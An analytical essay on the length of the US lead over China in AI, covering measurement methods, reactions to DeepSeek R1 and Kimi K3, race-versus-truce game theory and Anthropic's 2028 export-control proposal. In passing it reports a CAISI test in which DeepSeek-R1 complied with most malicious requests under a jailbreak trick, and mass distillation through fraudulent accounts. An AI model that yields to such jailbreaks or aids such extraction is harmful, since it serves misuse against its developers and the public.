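| March 2026 | Stanford AI Index | 2.7 per cent |
| April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 9 per cent |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6 per cent |
| July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months, on hacking |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware | 3 to 6 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | about 3 per cent |
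| October 2026 | Zhang, in China Daily | 2 to 3 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | up to 9 months |
| Late 2026 | ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 months |

For a few days in July 2026, the US lead seemed to be down to weeks after Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) placed K3 ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking based on users' votes. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lead, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 was close to the frontier on some abilities, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on finding and exploiting software flaws, The Decoder reported, and that ability matters a great deal to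 armies and spies.

Estimates of a six-to-seven-month US lead seem the most reliable for late 2026, since most people who state their method get a figure close to that. The lead may have grown slightly in the autumn. Tom's Hardware attributes this to tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and to better defences against distillation, and Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed releases because it lacked chips.

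### How a gap of 3 per cent can be a lag of six months

In March 2026, Stanford researchers wrote that the performance gap had "effectively closed". A month later, CAISI put it at eight months. Converting the score gap into months reduces the apparent contradiction between these findings.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In December 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, and Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models, scored 145.3. The gap of 8.7 points is less than 6 per cent of Gemini's score, but at 14 points a year it amounts to a lead of about seven and a half months. Release dates give nearly the same lead, since no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released eight months before.

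The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Epoch AI set GPT-5 at 150 and an older Claude model at 130. If it had subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would come to 16 per cent, and the lag would still be seven or eight months. Stanford's 2025 edition based its comparison on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers and the models earn ratings like those of chess players. If the 2.7 per cent is also a percentage of the leader's rating, and that rating is 1,500, the gap is about 40 points. Voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. People chatting with two models may barely notice a difference that matters a lot in long, difficult work.

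The conversion rate between points and months isn't steady either. Since January 2026, open models have trailed closed ones by an average of eight points and four months, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap should equal almost seven months. The gap in points doesn't match the gap in months because the leader advances in jumps. If the follower is level on Monday and the leader releases a much better model on Tuesday, the follower is then many points behind but only one day behind.

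The choice of tests can matter even more. In November 2026 the best American model scored 65 on testing company Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese model scored 47, which is 28 per cent lower. Weeks earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at about 3 per cent. Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models do badly, and Anthropic had released a stronger model. ChinaTechNews reported Bloomberg's figures without explaining how the analysts got them, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the tests. A government that watches percentages could conclude in October that its lead was gone and in November that it was large, even though Chinese models stayed roughly six or seven months behind.

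Unreleased models also make the measured lead uncertain. CAISI compared only released models, and Epoch AI dates a model from its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. At the end of 2025, Chinese developers still had not passed it, eight months after its release and twelve after its announcement, although the released version differed from the announced one. Chinese companies have unreleased models too. If they release models sooner after training than American companies do, which seems likely for firms that win users by giving models away, the real lead is longer than the measured one. Nobody outside the companies can check this, so each government has to guess what the other country's companies have not released.

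### What people did after the release

R1's release was close to a natural experiment on how states behave when a lead seems to shrink, because it suddenly changed what people in Washington believed about the US lead and neither government had arranged it. If a short lead makes cooperation easier, some sign of that should have appeared in the following months.

Investors responded first. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company in American stock market history, because DeepSeek's claimed costs suggested that AI might need fewer chips. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry.

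Anthropic and OpenAI asked Washington for help against DeepSeek. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that R1 was about as good and as cheap as the existing trend predicted, and that Washington should tighten its controls on chips. He feared that a temporary lead could become a lasting one once AI systems helped build better AI, and he wanted the United States to hold that lead. OpenAI told the White House in March that DeepSeek was under state control and suggested restricting the use of such models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring some releases forward. In August OpenAI published its first open-weight language models in more than five years, partly to compete with Chinese ones.

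Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January to cut off AI trade and research with China, and two members of the House introduced a bill in February to ban DeepSeek from government devices. In April the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party accused DeepSeek of spying, theft and evading export controls, and asked for tighter controls.

The administration was less consistent. In April it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July it allowed the sales again. The same month it published an AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, in which it ordered CAISI to test Chinese models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said the first results showed that DeepSeek still trailed the best American models. In January 2026 the administration also allowed sales of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful line, with a 25 per cent tariff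 and a cap on volume.

Sacks had argued in June 2025 for selling chips, saying that overly strict controls might backfire because China was only months behind. Amodei wanted tighter controls partly because China was close. Sacks later put the lead at six to nine months and argued for building faster because "every month counts".

Beijing treated R1 as proof that its approach was working. President Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a televised meeting with business leaders in February, and in April he told the Politburo that China should become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips. In July, three days after Washington published its strategy, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The proposal suited China, which wanted access to technology that others were withholding, and it included no limits on China's own models. China and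 the United States signed no agreement on AI that year.

### Whether a vanished lead is a reason for a truce

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a legal scholar, thought that Washington had drawn the wrong lesson. They doubted that the lead had vanished, but argued that if it had, the United States should race less. They compared the competition to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Someone who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts ten miles away might sensibly run, but if both are at the starting line and can agree to call off the race, they should.

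Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth −100 and a truce is worth zero. A state with a 95 per cent chance of winning expects 90 from racing and refuses the truce. At 50 per cent, each state expects zero from racing, so both prefer the truce if they dislike risk at all. A truce between equals also gives neither state a relative gain for the other to fear.

This argument depends on a truce being available, and Goldstein and Salib admit that runners who can only win or lose should "run like mad". If no truce is possible, extra effort near a tie might raise a state's chance of winning by five percentage points, which is worth 10 to it. If the state already has a 95 per cent chance, the same effort might add one point, worth 2. States near a tie therefore gain most from a truce, but they also gain most from racing if they can't get one.

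Goldstein and Salib reply that extra effort gains little when two states are tied, because the value of an AI advantage grows faster than its size. A state 5 per cent ahead might be 5 per cent more likely to win a war, and one 10 per cent ahead might be 20 per cent more likely. The rival can also cancel a small advantage by spending as much. This is a fair account of a contest with no finishing line, but it doesn't fit their footrace, where winning by an inch is enough, or a contest in which the first state past some threshold can stop the other. They also expect states to fear a threshold contest, since they warn that either country might attack to prevent the other from leaping ahead.

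They propose a truce in which the United States and China run a joint laboratory, with one American and one Chinese chief executive, and split profits and control equally. The laboratory would have to build the best models in the world, so that neither country could gain much by racing in secret. They cite New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, and argue that the most powerful AI will need industrial facilities too large to hide.

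An equal split removes the gap in gains, as when one state in a hypothetical deal gives part of its share to the other. But R1 makes checking compliance look harder than Goldstein and Salib allow. DeepSeek got close to the frontier with fewer chips than its American rivals by using better methods, which an inspector counting chips would not have seen. Goldstein and Salib answer that the same methods on a huge cluster would produce a far better model, so the largest clusters still matter most. That is probably right for the very best models, but it is less reassuring for a government whose lead is only a few months, since a small hidden advantage could erase it.

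Amodei, Goldstein and Salib agreed that R1 was still behind the best American model. Their main disagreement, which could not be settled by R1's test scores, was about what Washington could achieve. Amodei thought chip controls could preserve the US lead, while Goldstein and Salib thought a truce was possible and a race extremely dangerous.

### How much the reaction to R1 proves

Too much else changed in early 2025 for R1 alone to explain what followed. Trump took office on the day of the release and revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety within hours. The $500 billion data-centre project he announced the next day had been in preparation for months. A week before the release, the outgoing administration had published a worldwide system of chip controls. In April the United States and China entered a tariff war, and by the summer their negotiators were trading concessions on chips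 for concessions on other goods, which may explain the reversal over the H20 better than any view about the US lead. R1 also changed beliefs about the cost of AI, which probably moved Nvidia's shares more than the news about China did.

Nobody can say what the US government would have done without R1, either. Even so, a sudden fall in the perceived US lead was not enough to produce cooperation within a year. Goldstein and Salib were writing about what governments should do, so this result does not refute their argument. But anyone who expects a shrinking lead to calm a rivalry by itself has to explain why cooperation did not follow.

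Kimi K3 was a rough second test in July 2026, under the same president. Axios reported that officials had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months. When that lead seemed to disappear, the administration threatened China again, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), and officials raised the possibility of sanctions over alleged model theft. Rules on renting out chips became stricter later in the year. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026), Vincent Chow of the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Alibaba, a maker of rival models, listed questions then facing Washington, including control of access to American models, limits on Chinese ones and ways to spread American AI abroad. None of these involves an agreement with Beijing.

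Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks officials respond more to perceived threats than to measured lags. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she points out that tests kept showing China months behind through 2026 while people in Washington kept describing it as about to win. Many of them, she writes, are "still living in the DeepSeek shock". Several told her the United States should extend its lead first and then feel free to slow down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

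## The argument that AI leads do not last long enough to matter

Several writers argue that a state gains little from being ahead in AI, because its lead will be gone in months. If they are right, its rival also has little to fear from being slightly behind. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The follower acquires the leader's AI capabilities within months.
2. Armies and economies take years to absorb a new technology.
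3. The lead therefore closes before the leader can use it.
4. A rival's brief edge is therefore a weak reason to refuse an agreement that would benefit both states.

Most of the writers who supply these steps use them to support other conclusions. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that capabilities spread within months, so governments should not scrap safety rules for the sake of speed. The political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that armies take decades to absorb the most important technologies, which favours countries with strong industries. The technology executive Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, comes closest to joining the two claims. He thinks an American lead could disappear before the American military has approved the new model for use.

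The step about agreements is an inference from these claims and Powell's point that a rival's larger gain is a reason to refuse a deal only if the rival can use that gain to do harm. Graylin favours cooperation between the United States and China, but mainly because both face the same dangers from AI.

### How capabilities reach the follower

Abiri disputes the belief that a country should give up safety rules now in return for a lasting lead. Its supporters expect the lead to last because frontier data centres cost billions, the United States restricts chip exports, and customers find it costly to replace a model already built into their software. Abiri replies that Chinese models closed most of the gap in test scores between early 2024 and early 2025. During that period, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and it attracted $109 billion in private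 AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. A percentage gap in scores is a poor guide to the length of a lead, but developers with a tenth of the computing power have still stayed within months of the leader.

AI leads are short partly because any given level of ability soon becomes cheaper to reach. Abiri reports that training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. In the two years to October 2024, the price of running a model fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Falling costs help the follower reach the leader's old position but don't close the gap, since the leader can spend the same savings on a better model. The follower gains ground only if imitation is easier than progress at the frontier. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give some reason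 to think it is. Extra computing power and data may bring smaller and smaller improvements, and the follower can also learn from the leader's finished models.

Companies also give away work that helps rivals catch up. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) recall that Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. By Abiri's figures, developers released 65.7 per cent of new foundation models (large general-purpose models) openly in 2023, up from 44.4 per cent a year earlier. Those figures count minor and major models equally, and the best American models are closed, so open release mostly helps followers catch up with older work. Closed releases can help rivals too. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1 secret, but Arbel and Tokson think rivals such as DeepSeek still learned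 from its release that the approach worked.

Distillation, or training on a rival model's answers, is a more direct route. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), it lets smaller, cheaper models perform well without the cost of training from scratch. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

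Graylin doubts that distillation explains most of China's progress. He notes that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers and that American companies distil one another's models as well. China's progress may depend on both research and distillation, since a company needs good researchers to learn much from the answers of another company's model. The follower can distil only the models that the leader lets outsiders use.

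People carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Trade-secret law can stop engineers from handing over documents but not from using skills they have learned. Abiri cites a count in which 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. Many of them work in the United States, though, so the movement of researchers may help the leader as much as the follower.

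Theft could close a gap all at once, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, has the whole model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that quick fixes could bring them to four or five within a few months. A thief would still need enough chips and expertise to run the model and improve on it.

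Export controls on chips are the main American attempt to slow the follower down, and Abiri thinks they do little. DeepSeek got close to the frontier using H800s, chips that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with the controls. He also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls had hindered their innovation. But the study doesn't cover AI developers, and a shortage of chips does seem to hold back Chinese ones such as Zhipu. Arbel and Tokson themselves point out that some leads have lasted for decades. Their examples are stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits on chips, where the know-how lies in factories rather than in published papers. The AI lead therefore rests partly on a manufacturing lead that rivals have found very hard to overcome.

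These channels explain why Chinese developers soon match each American model, but they have not ended the American lead, which has averaged about seven months since 2023. By the time Chinese developers match one model, American developers have usually released a better one, so the United States nearly always has capabilities that China lacks.

### How long armies took to absorb electricity

Ding and Dafoe's evidence for slow absorption comes from electricity, which they consider a good guide to AI because both are *general-purpose technologies*. Such a technology keeps improving and has uses almost everywhere, but its full benefits come only after people redesign much else around it. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and changed their layout to suit. In American manufacturing,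 that happened mostly in the 1920s, four decades after the first practical dynamos.

Armed forces adopted new technology no faster. The physicist Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet first carried radio in 1900, but by 1914 its worldwide network was still patchy. Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, largely because radio would let officials on land reach captains at sea, which senior officers saw as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

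Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s. If it follows the course of electricity, its largest effects on armies will not come until around the 2050s. They concede that the adoption of new technologies may be speeding up, and they wrote before language models came into wide use.

Armies seem to be taking up language models faster than their predecessors took up radio. Graylin cites reports that American planners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model then twenty months old, in operations against Iran. He blames the delay on a certification process that can take over a year and on the need to remove safety restrictions designed for ordinary customers. The delay is much shorter than fifteen years, although using a model to plan one operation is a much smaller change than reorganising an army around it. But the delay is also much longer than the American lead. If Chinese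 developers were about seven months behind, they had matched that model about a year before the operations, so the American planners were not using anything that China lacked.

### What slow absorption does to a seven-month lead

Slow absorption can delay a lead without shortening it. Suppose American developers build a model seven months before Chinese developers match it, and each army then takes fifteen years to absorb it, as the US Navy did with radio. The American army still finishes seven months before the Chinese one. The claim that the lead closes before anyone can use it therefore does not follow from the two claims before it.

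The argument is stronger as a claim that a short lead gives only a small advantage. If the benefits of a technology build up evenly over fifteen years, a head start of seven months is worth about 4 per cent of the full benefit at any date. In the earlier invented contest over a territory worth 100, if an army that had fully absorbed the technology would have odds 12 percentage points better against one that had absorbed none of it, the head start adds about half a point. The state behind therefore expects to lose 0.5 from the lead, while the deal on offer gives it 10, so it should sign.

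This changes if one army absorbs the technology faster than the other. Suppose the leader needs fifteen years and the follower twenty. When the leader finishes, the follower is 72 per cent of the way there, so the gap is 28 per cent instead of 4, and the follower's expected loss is a little over 3. Most of that loss comes from the follower's slower absorption rather than from the leader having built the better model first.

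Ding and Dafoe think that countries do differ in this way. They argue against scholars who expected commercial technologies to spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armies. Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but it had no leading electrical companies and few trained people, and it depended on imported parts. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders sent by radio. Russia nearly kept pace with Britain in submarines, which needed far fewer specialists.

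Ding extended the argument to whole economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarises the book as arguing that a country's rise depends more on broad adoption of general-purpose technologies than on dominance in a few leading industries. A review quoted by the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, gives the example that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in the four industries credited with making the United States the leading economy.

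Japan had the opposite experience in the late twentieth century. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says that Japan's productivity kept up with America's in industries that made information technology but fell far behind in industries that used it heavily.

Ding's work should therefore only partly reassure a country that is behind. He told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies through its economy. If so, that advantage could outlast any lead in models. A Chinese government that agreed with him would have little reason to reject a joint pause in frontier development because its models were seven months behind. It might still worry about a deal that helped American companies put AI to use.

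### Why a small lead may not allow domination

Much of the fear about AI concerns a decisive strategic advantage, which would make ordinary rates of absorption irrelevant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to this fear by picturing AI progress as a series of capability levels. People who want to race tend to assume that reaching some level lets a state dominate everyone at the level below, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think domination may take a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. If the leader advanced one level every two months, a seven-month lead would be worth three or four levels, and a fifteen-level gap would require a lead of two and a half years.

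A close follower can also keep the gap small by distilling or stealing the leader's models. If it believes the leader is near domination, it can sabotage or attack the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive, since AI may help companies secure their systems and nobody knows how far governments would go to stop each other. They argue that even an intelligence explosion might not give the leader a decisive advantage, because very fast progress makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

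Arbel and Tokson add that a state could win lastingly only by disabling its rival permanently, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Many of China's nuclear weapons are not on networks that hackers could reach, so a state that tried this against China would risk nuclear retaliation. Powell's condition applies here too, because an advantage is of little use to a state if war would do it too much damage.

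### Hacking, and advantages that need using only once

A hacking unit is small and already works on computers, so it can start using a better AI model within days. The slow spread of electricity is therefore a poor guide to hacking. Ding and Dafoe's comparison with submarines supports this. The US Navy acquired the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Submarines had few uses and needed few specialists, which is also true of hacking tools but not of AI as a whole.

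In the invented contest, if the leader can absorb a capability at once, it has the full 12 points for seven months. The follower should therefore refuse the deal if the contest is likely to happen during those months.

Graylin thinks hacking advantages disappear too quickly to matter. In the spring of 2026, many people in Washington took Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, as proof that the United States was winning. Graylin cites benchmarks on which OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.5 did as well. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so the example shows one American company catching up with another. The American lead over China in hacking has lasted longer, and AISI's estimate of four to seven months would give a hacking unit plenty of time.

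A state may also need its advantage only once. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who doubts that the United States could monopolise superintelligence "unless the [decisive strategic advantage] is decisive immediately". Roggeveen replies that this depends on the kind of conflict. The United States used its two atomic bombs against Japan within a month of its first test, and the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. Coming second or third may have mattered less in the Cold War.

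The United States and China are not at war, and a surprise attack on a nuclear power would probably ruin the attacker as well. These points are a good answer to the fear of conquest, but a weaker one to uses of a lead that stop short of war. A state that steals the design of a rival's submarine still has the design after its lead has gone, and hidden access to a power company's network may last for years. Abiri concedes that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure, establish dominant standards or make breakthroughs in defence. Each of these would turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage. Whether seven months is long enough for any of them depends on the case, so a general argument about short leads cannot settle it.

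### Fear of falling behind

A state may also refuse to cooperate without any hope of dominating its rival. It may simply fear that the rival will go ahead while it holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice with payoffs for a state that can either race or hold back:

| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
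| Race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it | 3 | 1 |

Advocates of racing see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and each gets 2, though each would get 3 if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff of racing alone to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate. They conclude that racing is no longer the better choice whatever the rival does.

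With these payoffs, though, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. If leads are too short to allow domination, a state gains nothing by racing alone, but it still gets 0 if it holds back and its rival races.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. They also suggest that a mutual race may be much worse than the table assumes. If the payoff of a mutual race were below 0, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that races. They argue that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, and they want agreements with strong enforcement. Suppose a penalty lowers the payoff of racing alone from 3 to 2. Each state then does better by holding back if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to race. In this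 table, enforcement therefore does more than the short life of leads to make cooperation possible.

A small lead may even make the fear worse. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states are most tempted to sprint by cutting corners on safety when they are nearly level. That result depends on the winner gaining a large advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. But governments act on what they believe, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that foreign governments might be extremely concerned about powerful AI even though its strategic effects are still speculative. It proposes that the leader show it would not misuse its power, which the leader would have little reason to do if a short lead were reassuring enough by itself.

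### Secret work under an agreement

The estimates of how fast leads erode come from companies that publish research and sell access to their models. A state that meant to use its lead against a rival would do neither. If it kept its best model secret, the rival could not distil or download it, and might not know it existed. Researchers on a secret project would also find it harder to change jobs. The rival could still try to steal the model, but security would be much better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a race gives states a reason to keep their ideas secret. Capabilities might therefore spread most slowly when they pose the greatest threat to other states.

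An agreement to hold back creates the same difficulty, because a state that cheats will do so in secret. If the two states are seven months apart, a secret project that made seven months of extra progress could put the follower level with the leader, or double the leader's advantage. If the gap is several years, the leader would still be ahead even if it discovered such a project late. In the formal model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the more alike two countries are, the less time each has to respond to a secret advance, so an agreement between them needs more monitoring and ends sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that enforcers might have to respond to rather small violations.

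The danger of cheating, which Grieco's opponents emphasised, matters more when AI leads are short, because a partner the state does not trust could pull ahead with a few months of undetected work. The state has less reason to refuse to cooperate with a partner it trusts, since any advantage that partner gains will probably be small and brief.

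## Anthropic's proposal to lengthen the US lead to 12 to 24 months

Some people think a short lead is a reason to compete harder. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states this view most clearly in its policy paper *2028* (2026). It wants the United States to extend its lead over China from several months to between one and two years, and thinks talks with China about AI safety would go best from that position. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that the company published the paper on 14 May, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip controls.

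### Why a lead of a few months worries Anthropic

Anthropic expects transformative AI, which it likens to a "country of geniuses in a data center", to have arrived by 2028. It sketches two versions of that year. In the first, Washington has tightened its controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match the models American companies release in 2028. In the second, Washington has done little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster than the United States, its hackers get into more foreign infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across much of the world.

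Anthropic calls the second version "neck-and-neck". But it estimates that American models were at least several months ahead when it published the paper, so the future it warns about is similar to the situation at that time.

Anthropic's first reason for wanting a longer lead is safety. It argues that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. As evidence, it cites the safety record of Chinese developers. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures show that Chinese models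 were less safe, but not that a close race made them so, since the American companies were in the same race and did better.

Anthropic also fears what the Chinese government would do with AI as good as America's. It expects automated censorship and surveillance, and thinks an army could field a new capability "in weeks, not years". If so, a seven-month lead leaves plenty of time to use a new model. This contradicts the argument that armies absorb technology too slowly for a short lead to matter.

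The second reason is bargaining power. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks the prospects are best when the United States has a large advantage. It says a lead is necessary to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. Dulles made a similar case about American industry in 1955, and Fearon reads this as holding out for better terms.

Anthropic sets a target of 12 to 24 months for the US lead, but its paper does not commit anyone to slow down once the lead is that long. Anthropic also does not say how long a lead would have to be before Washington should start to bargain seriously, or what Washington should then offer. Qian's contacts in Washington were just as vague.

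### From chips to a lasting lead

Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line, yet it also thinks people will probably look back on 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. A contest that never ends would not normally have a last chance to get ahead, but Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power, or compute, leads to further advantage.

Most past gains in AI ability came from using more compute. Developers also need compute to find better methods, because doing so takes many experiments. As AI models take over more of the research, they will need chips to do it. An advantage in chips therefore leads to better methods and then to a durable lead in AI. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

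Anthropic worries that time is short, even if the gap in chips is widening, because Chinese developers get around the shortage by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models. Washington could also loosen its rules. Anthropic fears that if Washington lets Chinese developers stay close until AI does much of the research, the US may lose its chance to pull away.

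The proposal's weak point is the size of its effect on the lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthened its restrictions. By Abiri's figures, the United States already had about ten times as much in 2024, when Chinese developers closed most of the gap in test scores. The two ratios may not measure the same thing, and Anthropic can reply that smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation explain that progress. But if smuggling and distillation explain less of it than Anthropic thinks, stricter enforcement will add less to the lead.

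A lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would require Chinese developers to progress more slowly than American ones. Suppose Chinese models were seven months behind in May 2026, level with the best American models of October 2025. With a 12-month American lead in January 2028, they would be level with the American models of January 2027, having made 15 months' worth of American progress in 20 months, or three-quarters of the American pace. With a 24-month lead, they would be level with the American models of January 2026, having made only three months' worth of progress in the same 20 months. Even if the deadline is the end of 2028, a 24-month lead requires Chinese developers to move at less than half the American pace.

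Since 2023, Chinese developers have roughly kept up with the American pace. The lead may have grown slightly in the autumn of 2026, after the US tightened its rules on rented chips, so 12 months looks possible. A lead of 24 months would need a much sharper change in the trend, such as AI research speeding up only at American companies.

### What Anthropic asks Washington to do

Anthropic wants Washington to stop Chinese companies from getting American computing power by indirect routes. When the paper came out, American law restricted the sale of advanced chips but not remote access to them. According to a report Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic asks for more enforcement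 funding and tighter limits on the equipment Chinese firms need to make their own chips.

To stop distillation, Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that harvesting a model's answers through fraudulent accounts is illegal. It also wants American companies to be able to share information about such attacks with one another and the government. The two measures reinforce each other, because distilling a model requires a minimum amount of computing power.

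Finally, Anthropic wants American companies and agencies to adopt AI faster, and it wants the US government to promote American AI abroad so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese systems. It concedes that China could make up for weaker models by using them sooner and more widely. None of the three measures limits what American companies may build or release.

In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, warns that strict export controls push buyers towards substitutes and encourage other countries to develop them. He gives night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption as examples. Loose controls let the technology reach rivals, and he sees no reliable middle course. He compares the choice to a marathon, which a runner can win by going faster or by tripping a competitor,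 and he prefers going faster.

Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its own chips before the controls began and still cannot make enough advanced ones. China lacks the best lithography machines and cannot mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. This is a good reason to expect the controls to work for a few years, but a weaker reason to expect them to work in the 2030s. Reinsch's warning therefore matters more the later AI becomes decisive.

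Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a developer that races has less time for safety research at each level of capability, so it loses some of the safety that its lead was meant to provide. A lead gained by slowing the follower avoids this loss. Anthropic wants the United States both to slow the follower and to speed up its own development.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

All three measures would help Anthropic's business. The company sells access to closed models and competes with Chinese models that cost far less. Chip controls would weaken those competitors, rules against distillation would protect Anthropic's models, and government support abroad would bring in customers. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily made these points in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), citing a comparison that put Anthropic's prices at two to three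 times OpenAI's and dozens of times DeepSeek's.

American companies have used the threat from China to sell themselves before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

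Anthropic's interest in this policy does not make its case for it wrong. Nvidia has an equally clear interest in selling chips to China, and it calls the controls misguided. Amodei has also argued for chip controls since at least January 2025, and the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's own most advanced models in 2026. Anthropic's interest matters most for claims that outsiders can't check, especially how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. Most of the evidence on that comes from companies that sell the models being distilled.

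### What the follower sees

To Beijing, Anthropic's plan looks like an attempt to turn a lead of months into one of years. In the hypothetical deal between A and B, A could tolerate B's lead because it was shrinking. Lengthening the US lead removes that reassurance for China.

Anthropic also says that a commanding lead would give the United States leverage over Beijing on trade and strategic competition as well as AI. Fearon argues that states refuse useful deals when they expect the other side to use a relative gain to extract more later, and here an influential American company is recommending that the United States do this. China would have good reason to refuse a safety agreement that left the American lead in place, much as the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan.

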